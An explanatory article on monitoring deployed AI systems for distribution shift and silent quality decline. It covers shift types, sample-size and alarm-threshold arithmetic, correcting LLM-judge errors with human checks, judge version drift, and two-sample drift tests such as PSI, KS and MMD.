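# Monitoring deployed AI systems for distribution shift and silent performance decay

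## How an AI system gets worse without raising an error

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring whether its outputs are still good enough for its job. Developers test a system before release on data they have gathered up to that day, but the world later changes, as do the software and documents around the system. Distribution shift, which many engineers call drift, is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it now receives. Silent degradation is a fall in output quality that triggers no error, crash or latency alert. Distribution shift is a common cause of silent degradation, though far from the only one. Silent degradation affects predictive models, which turn a record into a number or a category; language models that companies rent over the internet; and agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a search engine or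 an order database.

### What ordinary monitoring misses

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in its book on running large services, recommends four measurements above all: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how much demand there is), errors (what share of requests fail) and saturation (how close the machines are to capacity). An AI system can look healthy on all four and still give wrong answers. A web server attaches a status code to every reply, such as 200 for success or 500 for an internal fault, but a 200 shows only that the server sent a reply. Google counts a success code with the wrong content as an error, but notes that only end-to-end tests can detect one.

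It is hard to write a test that checks whether an AI system's output is correct, because the test needs ground truth, the verified answer or outcome used to score the output. A web developer knows in advance what a page should contain, but a free-text answer to a customer has many acceptable forms, and the outcome a forecast predicts has not happened yet. An engineer can also infer very little from a well-formed output, because a classifier assigns one of its categories to any input, even noise, and a language model produces fluent text from almost any prompt.

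*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes faults in cloud systems that harm applications but that failure detectors miss. Language models can also turn an error into false content, as *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents in a personal-assistant agent. A logging bug saved an error page in the agent's cache. The language model downstream treated the error text as news and wrote an industry analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models). The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest, and every automated test passed.

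Wu recorded 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a system with 4,286 unit tests. They stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. The incidents all come from one system, and its operator classified them with an AI collaborator and no independent check. The collection includes only failures with a silent phase, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all failures are silent.

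Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives a share of 53%, based on 36 verifiable public incidents. The list is small and hand-picked, and one of the paper's leading examples is the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which few people would call AI. Bajaj's distinction between incidental and structural blindness is more useful. Blindness is incidental when a known check would have caught the failure but nobody had installed it, and structural when no signal available to the operator could have revealed the failure. Bajaj judges most of the drift, integration and evaluation failures on the list to be incidental, which is mildly encouraging.

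Tracking accuracy helps, but it doesn't catch every failure. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) names seven failure modes of agents, including tools that quietly degrade, that standard metrics such as accuracy, latency and error rate partly or wholly miss. Bajaj recounts a case from that work in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation windows while output diversity shrank by a factor of 6.5.

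### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for an input and y for the right answer to it. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of each pairing of input and answer. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y) is how common each right answer is. P(y | x) is the chance that a given answer is right for a given input, and P(x | y) is how common each input is among those with a given right answer. Statisticians classify shifts by which of these change and which stay the same.

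In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom have the disease. By January, an outbreak is under way and the detector flags 5% of patients. More patients have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray as it did before.

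In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a translation program moved to another region would need new answers for old inputs. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) takes a strict definition from earlier work that also requires P(x) to stay the same when inputs cause answers. The survey's example is a pattern of patches on a chest X-ray that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and might label COVID-19 afterwards.

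Label shift is easy to confuse with the other two because it also alters P(y | x). Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, the chance that a coughing patient has it is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), or about 0.8%. When 5% have it, the chance is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. The disease causes coughing as often as before, but a model that learned under the old rate will underestimate the risk. Because P(x | y) has stayed fixed, Lipton and colleagues can estimate the new rate without any new diagnoses.

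That estimate depends on an assumption about what has not changed, as does every method that works without fresh ground truth. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example: if every cat became a dog overnight and every dog a cat, but the pictures stayed the same, no one could detect the change from the pictures. A monitor that checks only inputs therefore cannot detect pure concept shift. Covariate shift is comparatively easy to detect but may do no harm, since a model can be just as accurate on the new inputs as on the old.

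### What can change while the weights stay fixed

A deployed language model product depends on the model's weights (the numbers set during training), several layers around them, and its users. The serving stack is the hardware, compilers, routing and sampling code that use the weights to produce responses. The harness is the software around the model: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request), the tools, the memory and the code that selects what text the model receives. Many systems also retrieve documents, such as help pages, and paste them into the prompt.

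Which of these changes count as distribution shift depends on what one includes in the system. It makes sense to include the weights, serving stack and harness, and to treat requests, documents and tool results as external data.

| What changes | Example | Distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A new product attracts harder questions | Yes: usually covariate or label shift |
| The facts behind an answer | A company shortens its refund period and nobody updates the help pages | Yes: concept shift |
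| Retrieved documents | An editor rewrites the help pages | Yes: the model receives different text |
| Results from tools | An outside database starts to return incomplete records | Yes: the tool is the same, its data differ |
| Harness | A developer edits the system prompt or replaces a tool | No: the system itself has changed |
| Serving stack | An engineer introduces a routing or sampling bug | No: the same request gets a worse response |

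The failures in the bottom two rows have happened in practice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes intermittently worse responses from Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. In April 2026, Anthropic withdrew a system prompt instruction that had hurt coding quality.

The remedies differ too. After a shift in the data, a team may need new training examples or corrected documents, whereas it can often undo a bad prompt edit in minutes. A monitor that compares this month's requests with last month's will miss a fault in the serving stack, because the requests have not changed.

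### A support agent in numbers

Consider an invented customer-support agent, all of whose numbers are illustrative. It handles 20,000 tasks a week. Half are simple requests, 30% are of medium difficulty and 20% are hard, and the agent succeeds on 90%, 80% and 55% of them respectively. Its overall success rate is

0.50 × 90% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.20 × 55% = 80%

So even in a normal week 4,000 tasks go wrong, and nearly all of them end in a polite, well-formed reply.

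If the share of hard requests rises to 30% and that of simple ones falls to 40%, overall success drops to 76.5%, or 700 more failures a week, even though the agent is as good as ever at each type. This change in the mix of requests is an example of covariate shift. If the mix stays as it was but a faulty prompt edit cuts success on hard requests from 55% to 37.5%, overall success also drops to 76.5%. Overall success therefore can't be used to distinguish the two cases, and latency and error codes may not change in either.

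The company can measure the success rate only by having people check a random sample of 3,000 tasks each week, so the result varies by chance. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error of the weekly figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 3,000), or about 0.73 percentage points. In 19 weeks out of 20, the figure will be between roughly 78.6% and 81.4%, so a reading of 79% doesn't prove that the rate has fallen.

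Suppose the company raises an alarm whenever the weekly figure falls below 78.8%. Three quantities describe how good that rule is.

The false alarm rate is how often a monitor signals a change when none has happened. Here it is about 5% a week, or two to three needless investigations a year. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a stated size. In any one week, this rule has about an 85% chance of detecting a fall in the true success rate to 78%, but only about a 39% chance of detecting a fall to 79%. Detection delay is the time, or the number of tasks, between a change and the alarm. For the fall to 79%, it averages about two and a half weeks, during which the agent handles some 50,000 tasks.

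Improving one of these numbers usually worsens another. Lowering the threshold to 78.3% makes false alarms rare, about one in two years, but the weekly chance of catching the fall to 79% drops to 17%, and the average delay grows to nearly six weeks. Checking more tasks makes this tradeoff less severe but costs more money.

### Do 91% of models degrade?

One widely repeated figure is that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), published in *Scientific Reports*. Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, uses the figure in the title of its page *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, and NannyML (2023), another vendor, explained the experiment behind it to its own readers.

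What Vela and colleagues counted was pairs of a model type and a dataset. They took four standard methods for predicting a number: penalised linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a small neural network. They applied each to 32 datasets: two on the weather in Basel, four on patient waits at hospital clinics, 15 on departure delays at American airports and 11 on the closing prices of individual stocks. That makes 128 pairs. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Every simulation trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, froze it, and tested it on data from a randomly chosen later time. The measure was the ratio

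E = (mean squared error at the later date) / (mean squared error at the time of training)

in which mean squared error is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. A ratio of 1 means no change. The study observed "temporal model degradation in 91% of cases", which comes to about 116 of the 128 pairs.

The paper doesn't define what counted as degradation or the age by which a model had to show it. Later, it treats a model as accurate while its error is below double the starting value, but only for a chart covering two sample datasets. It is therefore unclear whether the 91% includes pairs whose error rose by a few per cent over several years.

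The pairs were also not a sample of models in use. Vela and colleagues chose pairs in which the model fitted well at the start and the data had no gaps or abrupt changes, because they wanted to see whether models decay even when the data appear stable. Flight delays and stock prices account for 26 of the 32 datasets, so many of the pairs test the same two prediction problems. Vela and colleagues did not retrain any simulated model on a schedule, although many companies do this, and they included no language models or agents. The 91% figure therefore applies to frozen regression models on mostly similar time series, and it is not a failure rate for the systems companies run today.

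On one weather dataset, the neural network stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the linear model held steady. In other pairs of model and dataset, the typical error barely changed but the spread of errors widened, which an average would hide. I think Vela and colleagues go too far in concluding that "AI aging" is a phenomenon in its own right, which drift in the data may trigger but does not fully explain.

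A frozen model is a fixed function, so apart from sampling noise, its average error can rise only if the new data differ from the data on which it first scored well. The charts are evidence that such a difference can be too small to see in a plot of the outcomes, and that it can raise one model's error but not another's.

Fiddler AI's page, by contrast, attributes the decay to differences between production and training data, and doesn't mention how much depended on the choice of model. Regular retraining, the obvious remedy, may only partly help. Viquez Segura (2023) simulated continuous retraining in a thesis, *Performance estimation methods for diagnosing model quality degradation under covariate shift*, and found that it brought only partial relief, so a company that retrains every month still has to measure whether the newest model works.

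## Choosing what to measure and setting a baseline

A company can notice a decline only in something it measures, and people who monitor AI systems say they lack a trusted standard for choosing what to measure. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected such complaints in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They held three workshops in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers and sorted the statements by theme. They report more than 250 participants, although their workshop attendance figures add up to 216.

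Participants in Rao and colleagues' study said that they rarely had good ground truth and that tracking performance over long periods was a burden. They asked how to set a performance baseline and how large a deviation from it should prompt a review. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" The study is good evidence that practitioners find baselines hard, but Rao and colleagues tested no method and recommended no threshold, so it doesn't show which way of setting a baseline works best. Much of the arithmetic that practitioners need has been available for decades.

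### What each signal costs and misses

| Signal | Cost | Delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified outcomes, such as whether a refund arrived | Low if another system records them | Days to months | Outcomes may exist for only some cases |
| Human checks of a random sample | High | Hours to days | Checkers disagree and make mistakes |
| A fixed test set rerun on the production system | Moderate | Minutes to hours | It omits new kinds of request, and its answers go out of date |
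| LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs | Low | Minutes | Its errors are systematic and change with the judge |
| User complaints | Very low | Hours to weeks | Most people who get a bad answer never complain |
| Behavioural records, such as retries and tool errors | Very low | Seconds | The same behaviour can have opposite causes |

Verified outcomes are the best signal when they exist for every case, but often they don't. For example, a hospital that biopsies only the patients a model flags never learns how many cancers the model missed. Having people check a random sample of cases avoids this gap but takes a lot of time. At five minutes per check, the invented support company's 3,000 weekly checks would take 250 hours.

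Human checks also contain errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports human agreement of only 0.56 on a set of technical-support answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It is worth having two people check some of the same tasks to estimate how reliable their judgments are.

An LLM judge is far cheaper. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured $0.00156 per call for a strong judge and $0.000195 for a weak one, with about 600 tokens (word fragments) of input. At those prices, scoring the support agent's 20,000 weekly tasks costs about $31 with the strong judge or $4 with the weak one. The record of a long agent task can be many times longer than 600 tokens, which would raise the cost.

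Rerunning a fixed test set keeps the questions constant, so a changed score must come from the system or from chance. The rerun has to use the same harness and serving stack as customers, and even then it can miss a real decline. In *Anthropic*, a blog post on the company's 2025 postmortem, Willison quotes the company's admission: "The evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason Anthropic gave is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss a rise in errors along the way. Counts of retries and tool errors may reveal those errors.

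Complaints are useful for discovering a problem but are a poor measure of its size. Suppose 5% of the support agent's failed tasks lead to a complaint. In a normal week, 4,000 failures produce 200 complaints, and if the success rate falls by 3 percentage points, complaints rise to 230. But if the company makes its feedback button easier to find and 6% of failures now lead to a complaint, it receives 240 even though the success rate hasn't changed. One of NIST's participants warned that users either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

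Behavioural records have a similar weakness, since fewer retries can mean that answers improved or that customers gave up. A sensible approach is to estimate the success rate from random human checks and judge scores, rerun the fixed test set daily, and treat complaints and behavioural records as leads to investigate.

### What to log, and who may read it

A success rate is of little use for diagnosis unless people can tell which version of the system produced each result. For every task, the log should record the time, the model version, the version of the system prompt and tool definitions, the sampling settings and the documents the system retrieved. It should also record each tool call with its arguments, result, duration and any error. Where the provider discloses routing, the log should include it, because a fault may affect only some of the servers. NIST's participants described logs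 scattered across distributed systems, which can be joined if every component records the same task identifier.

The judge needs its own log, which should record its version, prompt and raw reply, and whether the software extracted a score. Yang and colleagues learned this from an experiment in which two judges debated an answer and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. Their software had counted any first-round reply it couldn't read as a vote for answer A and had saved no raw replies, so they couldn't determine how much of the gain came from the debate.

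Detailed logs conflict with privacy. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify a user without a name. Anthropic's 2025 investigation was hampered by internal privacy controls, which limit how and when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not reported as feedback. These limits protect users, but they leave engineers with a sample made up largely of complaints. A company can reduce the conflict by keeping versions, error codes and scores for a long time, deleting the conversation text early, and asking a random group of users for permission to review their conversations.

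### Measuring normal variation

A baseline is a system's measured performance while it works acceptably, together with the normal variation in that performance. A team can measure how much scores on a fixed test set vary by running the set ten or more times on an unchanged system. Suppose the support agent always succeeds at 350 of 500 test tasks, always fails at 50, and has a 50% chance of success on each of the other 100. Its average score is 80%, and the standard deviation between runs is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 1 percentage point. A fresh random sample of 500 live tasks would have a standard error of 1.8 points, because the tasks themselves would also vary from sample to sample. The fixed set is therefore more sensitive to changes in the system, but it cannot detect changes in the traffic.

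Live performance varies for reasons besides sampling, such as holidays and product launches. If the support company's weekly figures over eight ordinary weeks have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and sampling error alone would produce 0.73, then the true rate also varies, with a standard deviation of about √(1.2² − 0.73²), or 0.95 points. Extra checks won't remove that variation. The alarm threshold of 78.8% would then produce about eight false alarms a year instead of two or three. Eight weeks give only a rough estimate of the 1.2, so the company should revise it as more ordinary weeks accumulate.

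The company should also keep the original baseline fixed. If it compares each week only with the average of the previous four, a steady loss of a quarter of a point a week never looks larger than about 0.6 points, even though the agent is 13 points worse after a year.

### Breaking results down by segment

An overall average makes it hard to distinguish changes that affect different parts of the traffic at different times. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported very different symptoms. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three unrelated product changes had each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule.

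If the support agent's success rate on hard requests falls from 55% to 45%, the overall rate drops by 2 points, or 2.7 standard errors. The decline is much easier to see in the 600 hard requests in the weekly sample, where the standard error is 2.0 points and the 10-point fall is nearly five standard errors. Li found a starker difference in a partly simulated test, where a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, but a monitor that tracked topics separately detected it on the same budget.

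Segment rates also help distinguish a worse agent from harder requests. The company can weight this week's rate for each type of request by that type's share of requests in the baseline. If only the mix has changed, the result is still 80%.

Tracking more segments raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent segments and a 5% false alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. To limit this, Li's monitor divides the permitted false alarm rate among the segments, which makes each one slower to trigger an alarm.

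### How many tasks to score

A company should decide on the smallest decline that matters before it looks at the results. Otherwise, someone who has seen a 2-point fall can argue for a threshold of 1 point to flag it or 3 points to dismiss it. For the support agent, a 3-point fall means 600 more failed tasks a week, which the company decides is the smallest loss worth investigating.

Let p₁ be the baseline success rate and p₂ the rate after the decline. The number of scored tasks needed in each period is approximately

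n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% for a test that looks for change in either direction, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a fall from 80% to 77%,

n = 2.80² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The company's 3,000 weekly checks are just enough to detect a 3-point fall. Detecting a 5-point fall would take only about 1,090 tasks per period, but a 1-point fall would take about 25,600, which is more than the agent handles in a week. If the baseline covers so many tasks that its own error is negligible, detecting a 3-point fall takes only about 1,440 tasks in the new period.

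The formula assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently. Several tasks from one customer with one unusual problem provide less information than the same number from different customers, so the company needs more of them. The formula also assumes that the company runs the test only once, at a time chosen in advance. Repeating the test every day raises the false alarm rate well above 5%.

### How judge errors shrink a decline

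Suppose the company replaces its human checkers with an LLM judge that passes or fails each task. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good outputs that it passes. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If the true success rate is θ, the judge passes a share

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% has a pass rate of p = 0.7θ + 0.2, where θ is the agent's true success rate. It passes 76.0% of tasks when the agent succeeds on 80%, and 73.9% when the agent succeeds on 77%, so a 3-point fall in the true rate shows up as a 2.1-point fall in the pass rate. Detecting the smaller fall takes about 6,680 judged tasks per period, compared with 2,940 for a judge that makes no errors, which is affordable at a fraction of a cent per task.

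Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the equation, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1) = (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 80%

The two error rates have to be estimated from tasks that people have also scored, and the estimates are often uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a judge with a sensitivity of 61 out of 70, or 87%, and a specificity of 91 out of 94, or 97%. With 70 examples, the margin of error on the sensitivity is about 8 points either way. The study then applied both rates to 65,704 pairs of items, explicitly assuming they were constant across the set.

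In monitoring, that assumption is the weak point. Suppose the support agent's true success rate falls to 77% while its wrong answers become more convincing, so the judge's specificity drops from 80% to 70%. The judge would then pass 76.2% of tasks, slightly more than before the decline.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this is a practical danger when the model behind a system changes. Fiedler had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and computed q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's. In the more severe of the two subjects he tested, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A company that upgrades its agent should therefore remeasure the judge's error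 rates on the new agent's outputs.

Asking the same judge several times helps little. Yang and colleagues found that one small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Stronger judges were less biased, but one still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

### Correcting the judge with a few human checks

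Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge scores with a few human ones without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average score on all tasks and adds the average difference (human score minus judge score) on a random sample that both have scored.

In an illustrative week, the judge passes 76.0% of the support agent's 20,000 tasks. People check a random sample of 600 tasks and pass 474 (79.0%), while the judge passes 453 of the same 600 (75.5%). The human pass rate is 3.5 points higher, so the estimated pass rate for all 20,000 tasks is 76.0% + 3.5 points = 79.5%. On average, this corrects the judge's error whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient.

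*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance of this estimate, which can be written as

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (θ − p)²]/m

Here n is the number of tasks with only a judge score, m is the number of human checks and d is the share of tasks on which human and judge disagree. The first term is tiny when the judge scores everything, so precision depends mostly on d and m. With the judge described above, d is 12% and the standard error is about 1.44 points. The 600 human checks alone would give 1.63, and Rogan and Gladen's correction would give 1.93, worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues also found, in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, that none of the seven judges they tested made the corrected score more precise than human labels alone.

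A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they track the human scores. In this example the best weight is about 0.6, which makes the estimate 79.0% + 0.6 × (76.0 − 75.5) = 79.3% and lowers the standard error to about 1.25 percentage points. This judge is mediocre, so although it usefully reduces the number of human checks, the company would still need about 1,830 to match the precision of 3,000 without a judge. With a judge that was right 95% of the time on both good and bad outputs, it would need about 900.

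The human sample must be recent. If the company kept using a 4-point gap from the baseline period after the true rate had fallen to 77%, it would estimate 73.9% + 4.0 = 77.9%, and the 3-point fall would again appear as 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues demonstrate this bias in simulations and prefer Rogan and Gladen's correction because it can safely reuse old human labels. That holds only while the judge's error rates stay the same, which Fiedler's results make hard to assume, so fresh human checks every week are safer.

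The sample must also be random, or at least have known selection probabilities, so it can't consist only of tasks that customers complained about. Very small samples are risky too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels, and cites earlier work in which the method sometimes did worse than ordinary statistics when labels were very scarce. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), people labelled 5% of the items in three benchmarks, and the method's intervals contained the true value in about 89% to 95% of cases. Weekly monitoring needs a sequential version of the method, because these intervals are valid for only one look at the data.

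### When the judge itself changes

Replacing the judge can make measured performance fall even when the agent's actual performance hasn't changed. Suppose the support company switches to a judge with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The agent still succeeds on 80% of tasks, but the share that the judge passes drops from 76% to 71%.

A new version of an LLM judge can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Gemma seemed stricter, though the evidence was weak. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different and specific justification for each, so someone who read only the justifications would not have noticed the problem.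 In a later test, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar inconsistency in essay scoring. Scoring severity shifted in all five version updates it examined, and agreement with human markers clearly changed in four, sometimes improving and sometimes worsening. The models ran on a hosted platform, so some of the changes may have come from the serving stack.

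The first precaution is to request a dated version of the judge instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer model. Before a planned switch, the company should have both judges score the same stored outputs, including some from the baseline period. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on examples of known quality. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the company should not use it. If the new judge ranks the examples differently, the company should rescore its old outputs. If only the average score has moved, the company can adjust the scale. The procedure is promising, but Zhang and Yang set its thresholds after seeing part of their data and have tried it on only two later pairs of models.

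Unannounced changes to the judge need a continuous check. Li sets aside a fixed group of outputs with human scores and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. A decline in the agent cannot affect these stored outputs, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. Li tested this method on two real changes. It detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the monitored system. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also set off the main quality alarm, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

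The stored outputs have to resemble live traffic. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on the specially constructed examples but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool, and the smaller difference could be due to chance.

Prediction-powered inference also protects against a change of judge, provided that the same judge scores all of a week's tasks, including those that people check. If the new judge passes 71% of tasks and the true rate is still 80%, the gap between the human and judge pass rates on the checked tasks widens to about 9 points. Adding that gap to the judge's 71% keeps the corrected estimate near 80%.

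## Testing whether inputs or outputs have changed

Scoring outputs requires human time or a judge whose errors must be monitored. Comparing this week's requests with an earlier week's requires neither, because nobody has to know the right answers. Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test. It produces a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as a change.

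A two-sample test can show that the data have changed, but not that the system has got worse. Estimating any loss in performance requires further assumptions or correct answers for some of the new data.

### The procedure

The company first chooses a reference window from a period when the system worked acceptably and a current window to compare with it. If the reference window stays fixed, harmless changes accumulate. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, compared 11 years of loans with a fixed reference, and in later years ordinary change alone pushed the combined severity score to its maximum. A reference that moves forward with the current window avoids this but can hide a slow change, so running both is worthwhile. The two windows should cover the same days of the week.

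The next choice is which features the test compares, because it can't detect a change that those features don't capture. The features, called the representation, might be the columns of a table, the length of a message or a numerical summary of its meaning.

The company then computes a distance or a p-value. If it tests many features, it has to divide the 5% threshold among them, as it would among segments. With 20 features, this Bonferroni correction counts a feature as changed only if its p-value is below 0.25%.

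Finally, someone has to examine the segments that changed, because a feature can change even when the people it describes have not. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the example of a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing. Each customer then has an extra credit enquiry, so the model scores them as riskier even though their actual risk is the same. Where true outcomes are available, analysts can use the tests in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) to search for subgroups in which performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount.

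### Four ways to compare two windows

**Population stability index (PSI).** Banks use this measure widely to monitor credit models. An analyst divides a feature into k groups and compares each group's share in the reference window, qⱼ, with its share in the current window, pⱼ:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

The PSI is 0 when all the shares match and grows as they diverge. By convention, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one, although *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures, sets the upper threshold at 0.2.

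Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that neither threshold accounts for the sample size or the number of groups. Chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 with ten equal groups and 100 cases in each window, but about 0.0002 with three groups and 20,000 cases in each window. PSI also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one window but not in the other.

**Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test.** This test needs no groups. Let F(z) be the share of cases with a value of z or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two windows:

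D = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_current(z)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures D, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of messages used to have 50 words or fewer and 52% do now, D is at least 8 percentage points. The values must have a natural order, so the test suits message length but not topic. It can also miss changes in rare, extreme values. If 1% of replies become ten times longer and the rest stay the same, D cannot exceed 1 percentage point.

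Both PSI and the KS test normally compare one feature at a time, so they miss changes in the relationships between features. Suppose half of all requests concern billing and half come from new customers, with no connection between the two. If new customers later send all the billing requests but both shares stay at 50%, neither PSI nor the KS test will detect the change.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** This method compares many features together. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases from near 0 (very different) to 1 (identical):

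MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

If nothing has changed, cases are on average as similar across the windows as within them, and MMD is close to 0. To get a p-value, the software shuffles the cases between the windows many times and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the real one. With a suitable kernel and enough data, MMD can detect any difference in the joint distribution, including the billing example. However, two windows of 20,000 cases contain about 800 million pairs, so analysts usually subsample or approximate. The test's power also tends to fall as the number of features grows.

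**Classifier two-sample test.** *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes training a classifier to guess which window a case came from. The analyst labels the reference cases 0 and the current cases 1, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the windows have the same distribution, accuracy on n held-out cases should be 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√n). With 1,000 held-out cases, an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

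Suppose the support agent's mix of simple, medium and hard requests moves from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30. Even the best possible classifier could then identify which window a request came from only 55% of the time, because most requests would fit either one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives the test about a 94% chance of detecting this shift with 1,000 held-out cases, but only 41% with 200.

Unlike the other methods, the classifier lets an analyst see what is new by looking at its most confident guesses. Its main drawback is that training uses up data, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that this makes it unsuitable for small datasets. A classifier can also reach 100% accuracy by using a date or a ticket number, so the analyst should remove such fields before training.

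### Statistical significance, size and harm

With n cases in each window, the KS test is significant at 5% when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 8.6 percentage points for 500 cases, but only about 1.4 for the support agent's 20,000 weekly tasks. If 1.4% of requests moved from simple to hard, the success rate would fall by about half a point, or 100 tasks a week, far below the 600 at which the company had decided to investigate. Correcting for 20 features raises the threshold only to about 1.8 points, so the test would still flag shifts too small for the company to investigate.

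Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example, in which the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although few bankers would care about the change. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant, but none of the detected shifts mattered to operations.

One remedy is to set a minimum size for a change as well as a significance level. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an average effect size that does not grow with the sample:

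Γ = Σ qⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ| / √(qⱼ(1 − qⱼ))

The suggested threshold for an important value of Γ is 0.1, based on simulated credit data. In the bank customer example, Γ is 0.01.

Even a good measure of size does not measure harm, as three changes to the support agent show (all figures are illustrative):

| Change | PSI | Γ | KS gap | Success rate, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix moves from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 10 points | 76.5% |
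| Mix moves from 50/30/20 to 80/10/10 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 30 points | 85.5% |
| Mix stays the same, but a prompt edit hurts answers to hard requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76.5% |

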